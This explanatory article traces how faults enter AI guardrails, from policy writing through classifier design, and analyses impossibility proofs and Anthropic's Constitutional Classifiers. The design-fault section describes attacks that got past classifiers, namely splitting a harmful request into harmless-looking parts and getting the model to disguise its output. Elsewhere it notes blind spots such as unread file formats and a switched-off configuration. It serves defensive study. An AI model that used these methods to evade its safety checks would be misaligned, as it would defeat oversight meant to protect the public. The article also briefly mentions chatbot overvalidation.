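# The lifecycle of an AI guardrail: where weaknesses enter, from design to monitoring

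## What a guardrail does and how a fault becomes a vulnerability

A guardrail, or guard, is a component outside an AI model that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and can block, reroute or report what it finds. The guarded model is usually a large language model, which generates text in reply to a user's input. The input and the response together make up an exchange. *Position* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes the input, the output or both and determines whether and how to act to reduce the risk in them. Many guards are machine-learning classifiers. Some read text, and others, known as probes, read the numerical activations inside the guarded model while it runs.

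Guards supplement the model's own protection. Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, and these refusals come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The tutorial *LLM Safety Overview* lists trained refusals under model-level defences and guards under system-level ones. Because a guard is separate from the model, an operator can retrain or replace it without changing the model, and can add one to a model whose weights the operator can't access. The two defences can also fail separately. The tutorial describes models that refuse in conversation but answer when the same matter arises as a multiple-choice question, and a guard might stop such an answer.

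A block by a classifier and a refusal by the model can look the same from outside. In the programming interface of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both return the same "refusal" marker. Anthropic explains that another field identifies the classifier responsible for a block. An operator who counts only the refusals cannot tell how many came from a classifier.

### One request, step by step

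Suppose a nursing student asks an assistant to explain a laboratory report on a bacterial culture and attaches the report as a file. The application combines everything the model will read: the question, the earlier conversation, the file and perhaps some search results. An input check then examines some or all of this material, depending on its design. For its Fable models, Anthropic checks memory, files and search results as well as the latest message, so content the student never typed can trigger a block. The check produces a score, which software compares with a threshold.

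If the score is below the threshold, the request goes to the guarded model, which may still refuse it. If the model answers, an output check examines the text, either once the answer is complete or while the model is writing it. A check that runs during writing can stop an answer after part of it has been sent. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes both refusals that arrive before any output and refusals that arrive mid-stream, and it tells developers to discard the partial answer.

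When a check flags an exchange, the simplest action is to block it. Another is to reroute the request to a different model. If the student's question triggers the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The student then gets a weaker answer instead of none. A third action is to report the exchange, which leaves a record or brings in a person. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an input classifier that supplies only a score. The application then decides whether to allow the prompt, block it, route it elsewhere, ask for clarification, log it or escalate it to a human reviewer, so it can take the wrong action even when the score is correct.

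### Policy, threshold and rates of error

The policy sets out in writing what the guard should stop and what it should let through. It can be as short as a list of categories (violence, privacy, weapons) that the guard receives with each conversation. Anthropic writes a longer set of rules, called a constitution, and uses it to develop the classifier's training data.

Two rates describe how often a guard misapplies the policy. The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless exchanges it stops. The rates have different denominators, which becomes important below. The guard acts when an exchange scores above a threshold, so raising the threshold tends to reduce false blocks but increase misses. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, points out that software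 that watches computers for break-ins would miss nothing if it flagged every event, but would also raise a false alarm on every innocent one. Operators choose different thresholds between the extremes, and *HaloGuard 1.0* expects a consumer chatbot and a regulated business to apply different thresholds to the same scores.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that stopped almost all biology queries, including a "safety margin" of content that was very likely benign. In August 2026 the company announced that it had rewritten the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related reroutings by about 85% in its own tests. Raising the threshold alone would have reduced false blocks but increased misses, whereas a classifier that better separates harmful from benign content can reduce one without increasing the other. On misses, Anthropic reports only that the new classifier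 would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content.

Better engineering cannot always bring both rates to zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for language models that can generate every possible finite text. A program can guard such a model without error if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every output, whether it breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not estimate how often real guards err.

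Both rates describe only the exchanges that the guard examined. Coverage is the share of traffic on which the guard runs. If a guard catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it examines but runs on only 90% of traffic, it catches about 85.5% of all harmful exchanges, assuming they are spread evenly. They may not be, because people making harmful requests have a reason to look for routes the guard doesn't cover.

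### When harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 20 are harmful. Its guard catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 999,480 | 999,980 |
| All exchanges | about 519 | about 999,481 | 1,000,000 |

Only 19 of the 519 flags are correct, which is under 4%. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem. If $b$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-block rate, then

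$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m)+(1-b)f}$$

and with $b=0.00002$, $m=0.05$ and $f=0.0005$ this comes to about 0.037. The harmless exchanges outnumber the harmful ones by 50,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them swamps the true detections. Catching all 20 harmful exchanges would barely help: 20 correct flags out of 520 is still under 4%. Cutting the false-block rate to 1 in 100,000 would leave about 10 false flags, and roughly two thirds of all flags would then be correct.

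This argument comes from Axelsson, who imagined a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. He arrived at the same 1-in-100,000 requirement. He had to assume the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to get, and the 20 harmful exchanges above are also an assumption. He also believed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would quickly learn to ignore them all. Human reviewers could come to ignore a guard's reports for the same reason. A guard that blocks automatically avoids that risk, but it wrongly denies about 500 people a day an answer.

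A false-block rate of 0.05% is realistic for a good current system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a guard that flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial that records a guard's decisions without enforcing them. Its predecessor's rate was 0.38%. These figures are flag rates, the share of all exchanges on which the guard acts, rightly or wrongly. When harm is this rare, the flag rate nearly equals the false-block rate and gives almost no information about misses. The guard in the example has a flag rate of 0.0519%. If it missed all 20 harmful exchanges, the rate would fall only to 0.05%, a change too small to notice in the daily total.

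### Fault, failure and vulnerability

Engineers who study dependable systems have standard terms for what goes wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. The cause of a failure is a fault, which stays dormant until some input activates it. An active fault produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and the error causes a failure if it affects the service delivered. Many errors never do. A vulnerability is an internal fault that enables something external to harm the system. In a guardrail, a fault is a defect, a failure is a wrong decision that results from the defect, and a vulnerability is a defect that someone can exploit on purpose.

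An invented case shows how a fault can exist for years without causing a failure. A company's assistant accepts uploaded documents, and a converter extracts plain text from each one for the guard to read. The fault is that the converter returns an empty page for one outdated file format, and the guard scores an empty page as harmless. A few employees upload such files every year, mostly old invoices. The guard lets each file through without reading any of its text, which happens to be the right decision. The internal state is wrong each time, but no failure occurs, so nobody complains and the logs look normal. This can continue until someone sets out to learn what the guard does not read.

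Harmful content would almost never have appeared in the old format by chance, but someone looking for a weakness can combine the two deliberately and repeatedly. So a miss rate measured on ordinary traffic, however carefully, is a poor guide to an attacker's chances. The defect was exploitable from the day of release, whether or not anyone knew about it.

Some evidence suggests that trained classifiers routinely contain such dormant defects. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses formal analysis instead of attempted attacks. It defines mathematical regions meant to represent harmful content and computes whether each region lies entirely above the classifier's threshold. The analysis covered three guard classifiers, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and trained on toxic text. In every configuration tested, the region contained at least one point that the classifier would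 let through. The analysis does not establish how often real text would fall at such points, and the researchers trained all three classifiers themselves, for a single domain.

### Where faults enter and why they stay hidden

A guard's life runs through seven stages: policy, design, training, testing, integration, operation and repair. People first write down what the guard should stop. They then decide what it will read and when it can act, train it on examples, and measure its performance. They connect it to an application and run it on live traffic, where users and the guarded model both change. When it fails, they repair it. Dong and colleagues give a similar sequence, from specification to production release, and argue that developers should build guardrails with the systematic process used for safety-critical software. Operation and repair also belong on the list because Avižienis and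 colleagues count maintenance as a form of development, open to the same kinds of fault. Anthropic's biology update went back almost to the start, with new rules, comments from experts, new training data, retraining and then verification.

A fault can enter at one stage and become apparent several stages later. Suppose a policy omits a category of harm. The people who label training examples follow the policy and mark that category as harmless, and the classifier learns to allow it. The testers take their expected answers from the same policy, so they count the guard's wrong decisions as correct. The guard also passes its integration tests, which establish that it runs. Once it is live, the logs record a routine pass. Because these checks all compare the guard with the policy, none tests whether the policy covers the harm it was supposed to prevent. Avižienis and colleagues describe the general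 case, in which a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable, and people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

Testing won't reveal a gap in the training data if the test set has the same gap, and a test of the classifier alone cannot reveal that the application never calls it. The stage at which a failure appears is therefore weak evidence of where the fault entered. An investigator who starts with the classifier because it gave the wrong answer may be looking several stages after the one that introduced the fault.

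### Dividing the lifecycle by attack surface

Dividing the lifecycle into stages of work shows when a fault enters, but is less useful for finding out who can reach it. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) instead divide the life of a language-model system by its security concerns. They start a new stage where there is a change in who might attack, what is exposed or how an attacker would get access, if the change is large enough to alter those concerns. This gives 32 stages in four layers: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. Twelve operational functions, such as automated deployment and drift detection, run alongside the stages.

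Batzolis and colleagues use the training of the language model as their worked example. A workflow diagram may show fine-tuning as a single step, but they split it because corrupting the example answers requires access to different files and people than corrupting the human preference rankings. A team that treats fine-tuning as one step may protect the example answers and leave the rankings unprotected.

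The 32-stage model also divides up the guardrail, which a workflow diagram would probably show as one box with one owner. Input validation, output filtering and monitoring are separate stages of the application layer, and guardrail configuration falls under operations. Any user can reach input validation through the ordinary product and send probing requests to work out the filter's rules. Users can't reach the configuration, but an intruder who takes over the deployment pipeline could switch the guard off and suppress the alerts that would have revealed it. Testers who only type prompts into the product will never find that weakness. The model also includes a loop from user feedback to training data, through which hostile feedback can enter the next version. Developers who use complaints about wrong blocks to narrow a guard, as Anthropic does, have reason to vet those complaints first.

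Batzolis and colleagues derived the stages from existing literature and call their rule for drawing boundaries a guiding heuristic. They illustrate the model with three security incidents but don't measure whether teams that adopt it find more faults. They concede that having so many units adds overhead, and suggest adopting the model in steps. For a small team with one guard, the useful part may be the habit of asking who has access to each piece of it.

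They assigned to particular layers 33 requirements from the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Ten of the eleven on the data and model layers shape decisions, such as which data to collect. All 22 on later layers, starting with the handover between model and distribution, require evidence such as documentation, logs and incident reports. The researchers describe the mapping as interpretive, and it covers whole language-model systems. If it also applies to guards, an operator could log every block and meet all the later requirements without anyone outside ever having examined the policy behind those blocks.

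## Specification errors: when the policy itself is wrong

A specification error occurs when a guard applies its policy correctly and the result is still wrong, whereas in a classification error the guard fails to follow a policy that would have produced the right result. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant to answer questions such as a nurse's query about a drug dose, but the assistant's policy forbids medical advice. A guard that blocks the nurse's question is following the policy, so the fault lies in the policy. If the guard blocked a question about the canteen's opening hours, which the policy allows, the fault would lie in the classifier.

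More training examples can correct a classifier's errors, but examples labelled under a faulty policy train the guard to repeat the policy's mistake more reliably. To find out whether the policy or the classifier is at fault, an investigator can give the exchange and the policy to several careful readers without showing them the guard's verdict. If they reach the same verdict as the guard and the outcome is still unacceptable, the policy needs changing. If they agree on the opposite verdict, the classifier is at fault. If they disagree with one another, the policy's wording doesn't settle the case, and it means little to call the guard right or wrong until someone rewrites the policy.

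A guard that reasons better can still fail if its policy is wrong. *ConsisGuard* (2026) presents a guard that reasons from a written constitution, and warns that incomplete or ambiguous policies may still lead to failures. *CourtGuard* (2026) concedes that the quality of the constitution limits even a model that follows it to the letter.

### Four kinds of specification error

A policy can be wrong because it leaves out a harm. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 11 categories for Llama Guard 2, an open guard that other developers can use, and none covers defamation or false information about elections. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, including both. An answer that invented a criminal record for a living politician fits none of the original 11 categories well, so Llama Guard 2 could have passed it while following its list exactly.

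Developers may also discover a harm only after people have used a product for some time. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company was adding emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its baseline safety tests. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, read one user's transcript and concluded that over 80% of ChatGPT's messages should have been flagged for faults such as overvalidation and unwavering agreement. One transcript can't show how common these faults are. But no category in Llama Guard 4 names them, so a guard could apply that policy correctly to the whole conversation and block nothing.

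*CourtGuard* offers a rough measure of how much a fuller policy improves accuracy. Its system retrieves rules from written policies, has language models debate whether an exchange breaks them, and has a judge model decide. The experimenters first supplied a policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and then added OpenAI's usage policies. With the same model and the same two rounds of debate, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.7% on the JailJudge benchmark, but by only 0.9 points on the WildGuard benchmark. Some of the gain may have come only from OpenAI's rules resembling the ones behind the benchmark labels.

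A policy category can be too broad for the product that uses it. Llama Guard 4's "Specialized Advice" category covers responses that contain specialised financial, medical or legal advice, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, which reproduces Meta's definitions. That may suit a general chatbot whose operator doesn't want it to give medical advice, but in a tax adviser's product it would block most of what customers pay for. Breadth is not always a mistake, as Anthropic knowingly chose a wide safety margin in biology and accepted the false blocks.

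**Conflicting rules.** Rules can conflict when a policy says what the assistant must do as well as what it must not. Prohibitions alone can't conflict, because a guard that blocks everything obeys them all. Imagine a pharmacy whose policy forbids medical advice but requires the assistant to tell anyone in an emergency what to do until help arrives. A parent writes that a child has swallowed some tablets. Any useful answer breaks the first rule, but blocking it breaks the second. If the policy doesn't rank the rules, each person who labels training examples has to rank them, and the guard learns a mixture of their choices. Blocking is not automatically the cautious option. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that withholding a warning or a remedy can itself cause harm.

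If a policy defines violations but not how to respond to them, whoever writes the connecting software chooses the response. For example, Meta instructs Llama Guard to output "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. The next step is left to the application, which could block the exchange or have the guarded model give a partial or high-level answer, an option that OpenAI describes in *Helping people when they need it most* and built into GPT-5's training.

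The policy should also specify whether to tell the user what happened. In its October announcement, OpenAI mentions rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models but doesn't say whether ChatGPT tells the user. The policy should also state what each category code triggers, because a code's meaning can change between model versions. S5 means specialised advice in Llama Guard 2 but defamation in Llama Guard 4, so an operator who sends S5 flags to a medical reviewer would send that reviewer defamation cases after upgrading.

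### How published policies differ

Developers often start from a published taxonomy, a structured list of harms. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, reports that the field does not fully agree on how to define the categories. Several laboratories use the MLCommons taxonomy as a reference point, while other organisations keep their own definitions. Llama Guard 4 follows the MLCommons taxonomy and adds one category. *SingGuard* (2026), a guard for text and images, uses its own scheme of eight main categories, including one for benign content.

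| | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 | *SingGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 11 categories | 14 categories | 8 headings, 27 categories, over 80 risk types |
| Professional advice | a category | a category | no main heading |
| Politics | no category | false information about elections and voting | politically sensitive content |
| Cruelty to animals | no category of its own | an example under violent crimes | a main heading |
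| Agents and tools | no category | abuse of code interpreters | agent safety |

Neither of the two newer schemes is stricter throughout. A satirical poem about a head of state that makes no false factual claims fits no category in Llama Guard 4 but might count as politically sensitive under *SingGuard*.

Matching category names across datasets does not reconcile their policies. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined samples from nine safety datasets and merged their overlapping categories into 19, then into 15. It found that carrying the old labels over to the new categories introduced mismatches and noise, so it relabelled the entire collection.

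The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found inconsistent policies across datasets and guards, and more inconsistency in judgements of prompts than of responses. Prompt judgements probably vary more because a prompt can lead to either a harmful or a harmless answer, so the labeller has to guess. Llama Guard 4 has this difficulty because its definitions all describe kinds of response, but Meta also offers the guard for screening prompts.

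### One question under two taxonomies

Suppose a user asks whether they can safely take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The assistant might reply that some combinations can harm the kidneys and that a pharmacist can check the user's particular drugs. Or it might name a dose and tell the user not to worry.

Under Llama Guard 4, the reply with a dose is fairly clearly unsafe. It contains medical advice, and if the combination is dangerous, it also breaks the part of the category that forbids describing dangerous activities as safe. The cautious reply is harder to classify. It gives medical information and recommends a course of action, but the definition doesn't explain what makes advice "specialized". One labeller could reasonably pass the reply because it resembles a notice on a medicine packet, and another could block it because it concerns the user's own medicines.

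*SingGuard* has no main heading for professional advice. Its nearest heading covers real-world crime and public safety, and a cautious reply about a painkiller hardly belongs there. The reply with a dose might belong if a labeller treats dangerous personal advice as a matter of public safety, or if one of the finer risk types covers it. On the main headings alone, both replies look benign. The written definitions therefore conflict on at least one of the replies and are unclear about the other, even if no classifier makes a mistake. The trained guards' verdicts might differ from what the definitions imply, since the guards also learned from labelled examples.

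### Adopting a guard trained on someone else's policy

A deployer can edit a guard's written policy, but the edit doesn't change the guard's training. In Meta's template, the harm categories are a field in the guard's instructions, so a deployer can remove "Specialized Advice" by deleting a line. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) tested guards on custom policies, including bans on financial and tax advice, and notes that such policies can directly contradict what a guard learned in training.

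*LPG* (2026) tested how much guard models rely on the written policy. The test used exchanges that broke a policy and deleted only the rules that each exchange broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64%, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been defensible, if the exchange also broke a remaining rule that the labels had missed. But such labelling errors would affect all three models, so they don't easily explain why the specialised guard did so much worse.

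Adopted guards can also miss what the new policy forbids. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards against platforms' official safety policies and found that performance varied widely between categories. The guards had higher precision than recall, so they produced more missed violations than false alarms. An adopted guard could therefore keep enforcing some deleted rules while barely enforcing some new ones.

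Published scores may not reveal that a policy is wrong. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers have trained and evaluated the Llama Guard models on one taxonomy at a time, first one with six categories and later the 13 MLCommons hazards. Meta leaves rival guards out of its comparisons because they typically follow other policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes a more informative test for image guards, in which the image stays the same and the correct verdict changes with the policy. Guards that read a new policy at run time are one response, but their verdicts still depend on what the policy says.

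### The proof that links perfect guards to decidable policies

If policies were complete and clear, a guard might seem able to enforce them perfectly. Two arguments published in 2026 deny this. The theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* rests on four premises:

1. The model is a program that turns a prompt and some random choices into a finite text.
2. Every finite text is a possible output of the model.
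3. The policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts.
4. The guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always returns a verdict, block or pass.

If an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, the guard can simply run it. Conversely, a perfect guard provides such an algorithm. To decide whether a text $w$ is forbidden, one can try prompts and random choices in order until the model produces $w$, then run the guard on $w$ with that prompt. The search must end because every text is a possible output. Where no such algorithm exists, any guard must be wrong about infinitely many texts, because a programmer could fix a finite number of errors by adding a list of corrections.

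For some policies, no algorithm can correctly decide every case. One example is a ban on any program that would perform a harmful action when run. From any program $P$, a programmer can build a second one that runs $P$ without carrying out $P$'s actions, then performs the harmful action only if $P$ finishes. Deciding whether the second program is harmful would reveal whether $P$ finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Checking text against a list of banned phrases is easy. Software that monitors a program while it runs can also enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, if it detects every action and can stop it in time.

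The premise that every text is a possible output is false for a model with a maximum output length. Such a model has finitely many outputs, so in principle a table could hold the correct verdict for each, as the paper notes. But nobody could build that table, because a model that writes 1,000 word fragments, choosing each from 100,000, has $10^{5000}$ possible outputs. A compact guard might do the same job, but the theorem gives no way to find one. The paper also cites a result by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters need not exist even where exact ones do. For products with a length limit, the obstacle is therefore computing resources.

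The paper shows that a guard with very few errors exists for ordinary use. For any tolerance $\delta$ above zero, one can collect enough outputs to account for more than $1-\delta$ of what the model is likely to produce. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs in this collection never lets a forbidden one through, and it blocks a permitted one with probability below $\delta$. But somebody has to know which outputs in the collection are permitted, which takes labour and agreement.

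The paper gives a lower bound on the loss from people who search for the exceptions. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of uses is hostile, a hostile user gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability $\sigma$, and each success causes a loss of at least $\lambda$. The expected loss per use is then at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however accurate the guard is on average. The theorem doesn't supply these quantities, so they have to be measured.

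The theorem assumes that the policy is a fixed set of texts, which is its most relevant premise for specification errors. "Specialized medical advice" doesn't define such a set until someone decides whether it covers cases like the cautious reply about ibuprofen. Because the theorem takes the set as given, even a perfect guard would enforce any mistakes in the policy.

### Vassilev's argument that every set of guardrails can fail

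Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, makes a more sweeping claim. The institute's press release of June 2026 puts it this way: no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts, meaning prompts designed to defeat them. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* carried the claim in its headline. The proof is in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and it runs as follows:

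1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with a harmless preface.
2. A guard is a checker that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify.
3. Take the statement "every program that prints the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
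4. Now write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs, and prints the first $x$ for which the checker confirms the statement. Its length is a constant plus about $\log_2 n$ bits, so for large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits.
5. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than $n$ bits would have printed $x$, although the checker had just confirmed that no such program exists. So the checker never confirms the statement, even where it is true.
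6. Therefore some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

Most of this argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true mathematical statements can't be proved within a given set of rules. The final conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, because the unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guard can block a prompt without knowing anything about such programs. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing one particular word forbids infinitely many prompts, so the argument applies to it, yet a simple text search catches every one of them.

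To address the objection that real prompts have a maximum length, Vassilev offers a second theorem for models with a finite context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It needs an $n$ larger than the search program but smaller than the shortest program that outputs at least one forbidden prompt. A program can output any prompt by quoting it, so the shortest program is at most barely longer than the prompt. A window of a million tokens, at Vassilev's average of four characters each, holds about 32 million bits, so $n$ can't be much larger than that. But the search program has to contain the checker. Llama Guard 4, for example, has 12 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, or about 190 billion bits. With a checker that size, no suitable $n$ exists unless someone can compress it several thousandfold.

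The proof covers the case in which the statement is false of every forbidden prompt. The theorem is satisfied in that case because the checker doesn't confirm the statement, but failing to confirm something false isn't a weakness in a guard. Using a much smaller checker would avoid the size problem, but the statement would still be about the wrong property.

Vassilev also argues informally that human language is too ambiguous for any finite set of rules. He gives the example of a request to show how people break the encryption banks use, which could be a historical question, an academic one or a request for help with an attack. This ambiguity is closer to the difficulty policy writers face than his theorem is. According to NIST, he recommends constant red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat the system), continuous updates, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly. Years of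 successful attacks are reason enough to follow this advice, even without the theorem. Like the theorem about decidable policies, his proof doesn't estimate how often guards fail.

### Writing a policy that people can apply

Operators can reduce specification errors before they train anything. Subject experts are the people most likely to find an omitted harm, because they know of cases the policy's writers have never seen. OpenAI describes a process in which staff map possible harms, begin to measure them, and have outside specialists review the definitions before anyone changes the model. More than 170 clinicians contributed to its mental health work, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the models' responses. That work concerned the model's own behaviour, but writing a guard's policy requires the same kind of knowledge. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* adds that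 a policy should state which errors are acceptable, at what rate and under what conditions, and who reviews the cases that go wrong.

Experts don't always agree with each other. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same conclusion about whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of comparisons. Disagreement on that scale limits what any guard can achieve. Where two experts agree, a guard can match both, but where they disagree on a yes-or-no question, it can match only one. If they agree on a share $p$ of cases, the guard's average agreement with the two is at most

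$$p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2}$$

With $p$ at 74%, the ceiling is 87%. A guard that scores 95% against one clinician's labels has partly learned that clinician's opinions.

The percentage of agreement can also flatter a vague policy. If two labellers each mark 90% of exchanges safe at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

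$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Calculating it separately for each category shows which definitions need rewriting.

Worked boundary cases are the most direct way to improve a definition. For each rule, the writers give one exchange that falls just inside it and one that falls just outside, and explain why. A policy on medical advice could include both replies about ibuprofen. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, three language models independently labelled each conversation, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed on both safety and category. That settled 20,133 samples. Human annotators then judged the disputed conversations using strict definitions and standard examples. The models may all make the same mistakes, so it would be sensible to have people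 also check a sample of the unanimous labels.

Labellers should decide before they see the guard's verdict, because a persuasive explanation can lead them to agree with a verdict they would not have reached alone. *CourtGuard* reports agreement with a legal expert on 31 of 33 privacy and intellectual-property cases (93.9%), but the expert was reviewing the system's verdicts and reasoning.

Agreement between labellers can't reveal a harm that the policy omits, because they all follow the same policy. Labellers therefore need a way to report exchanges that seem harmful to them but that the policy permits, and someone with the authority to change the policy has to read those reports.

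Some cases will stay disputed however carefully people write the rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* introduces a third label, "Controversial", for exchanges whose classification may reasonably differ with context or policy. Each deployer can choose a strict mode, which treats these exchanges as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The policy still has to specify what the application does with such an exchange and what it tells the user.

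## Design faults: what the guard can see and when it can act

A guard has a design fault when the information it needs never reaches it or reaches it too late. More training data cannot fix this, and the guard will fail even with a sound policy and a well-trained classifier.

Suppose a guard reads only responses, and the same response appears 1,000 times. In 990 cases it answers a harmless question, and in the other ten the user's input gives the same words a harmful meaning. The guard gives all 1,000 the same score because the text is identical. Depending on the threshold, it either passes them all and misses the ten harmful cases, or blocks them all, including the 990 harmless ones. More training examples would only teach it that this text is harmful 1% of the time. The guard has to read the input as well to tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones.

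An investigator can test for such a fault by giving a careful person the policy and exactly what the guard had received when it made its decision. If the person can't tell whether the exchange is harmful until they see all of it, the design is at fault. If they can tell from what the guard received, the fault is more likely in the training.

### Two blind spots in the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

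Anthropic has published both a design with faults of this kind and its replacement. The company's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. An input classifier read the whole prompt, and a separate output classifier read the response as the model wrote it, without access to the prompt. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated whether the complete response would be harmful, and the system stopped the response if the estimate passed a threshold.

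Sharma and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty and trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up a code or would otherwise make the response impossible to understand without the prompt. Catching disguised responses therefore depended on a classifier that had to decide before any response existed.

Later testing by Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that got past this arrangement. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into many harmless-looking parts, which the guarded model puts back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its response, sometimes so thoroughly that the text makes sense only when read with the input.

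Missing a harmful response that can only be understood alongside its input is clearly a design fault, because the output classifier can't see the input. Some disguises, such as standard encodings, are less clear-cut because they can be read without the input, and a classifier could be trained on more examples to recognise them. Reconstruction is also less clear-cut, because the input classifier receives all the parts and a powerful enough classifier could assemble them. In practice, the guarded model assembles them after the input classifier has given its result.

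Both kinds of attack tend to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two attacks that combined splitting with disguise. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. An attacker who gets past the guard may receive poor answers, but the difference between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

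### Reading the response beside its input

The redesign Anthropic published in January 2026 began by replacing the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. This classifier first scores the prompt alone, so it can block a request before the model writes anything. As the model writes, it scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the response so far. This makes it easier to recognise parts that looked harmless in the prompt when the model starts to reassemble them, and to detect a code beside the text that set it up. Processing the prompt again for every batch would take a lot of compute, so the system stores and reuses those computations.

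Cunningham and colleagues let their standard input classifier read the response as well, without training a special classifier for the task. Human testers then found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, which is good evidence that the earlier design had withheld useful information. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the model that now read the responses was also larger than the old output classifier, and some of the improvement may have come from its size.

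The larger model also made the guard more expensive. If the computing cost of the 2025 design is 100, the exchange classifier's was 150.

### Screening cheaply and escalating

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a cheap guard screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a costlier one. Their first stage was an exchange classifier about a third of the size of the second. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost per exchange is

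$$C=c_1+e\,c_2$$

If the first stage uses a third as much compute per exchange as the second ($c_1=c_2/3$) and 10% of exchanges are escalated ($e=10\%$), which is roughly the actual share, the cascade uses about 43% as much compute as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that because it processes every exchange. On a scale where the 2025 design's compute is 100, the cascade's was 27.8. Part of the drop from 150 came from a newer classifier model and more efficient software.

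The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check, which the user never notices. Suppose it wrongly flags 100,000 out of 1,000,000 harmless exchanges. If it blocked them all, the false-block rate would be 10% and the product would be nearly unusable. If the second stage clears 99.5% of them, only 500 exchanges are wrongly blocked, or 0.05% of the total. The designers can therefore set the first threshold low. Cunningham and colleagues chose one that flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test collections.

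Misses work differently. An exchange that the first stage passes never reaches the second, however good the second is. If the first stage misses a share $m_1$ of harmful exchanges and the second misses a share $m_2$ of those it receives, the cascade misses

$$m=m_1+(1-m_1)\,m_2$$

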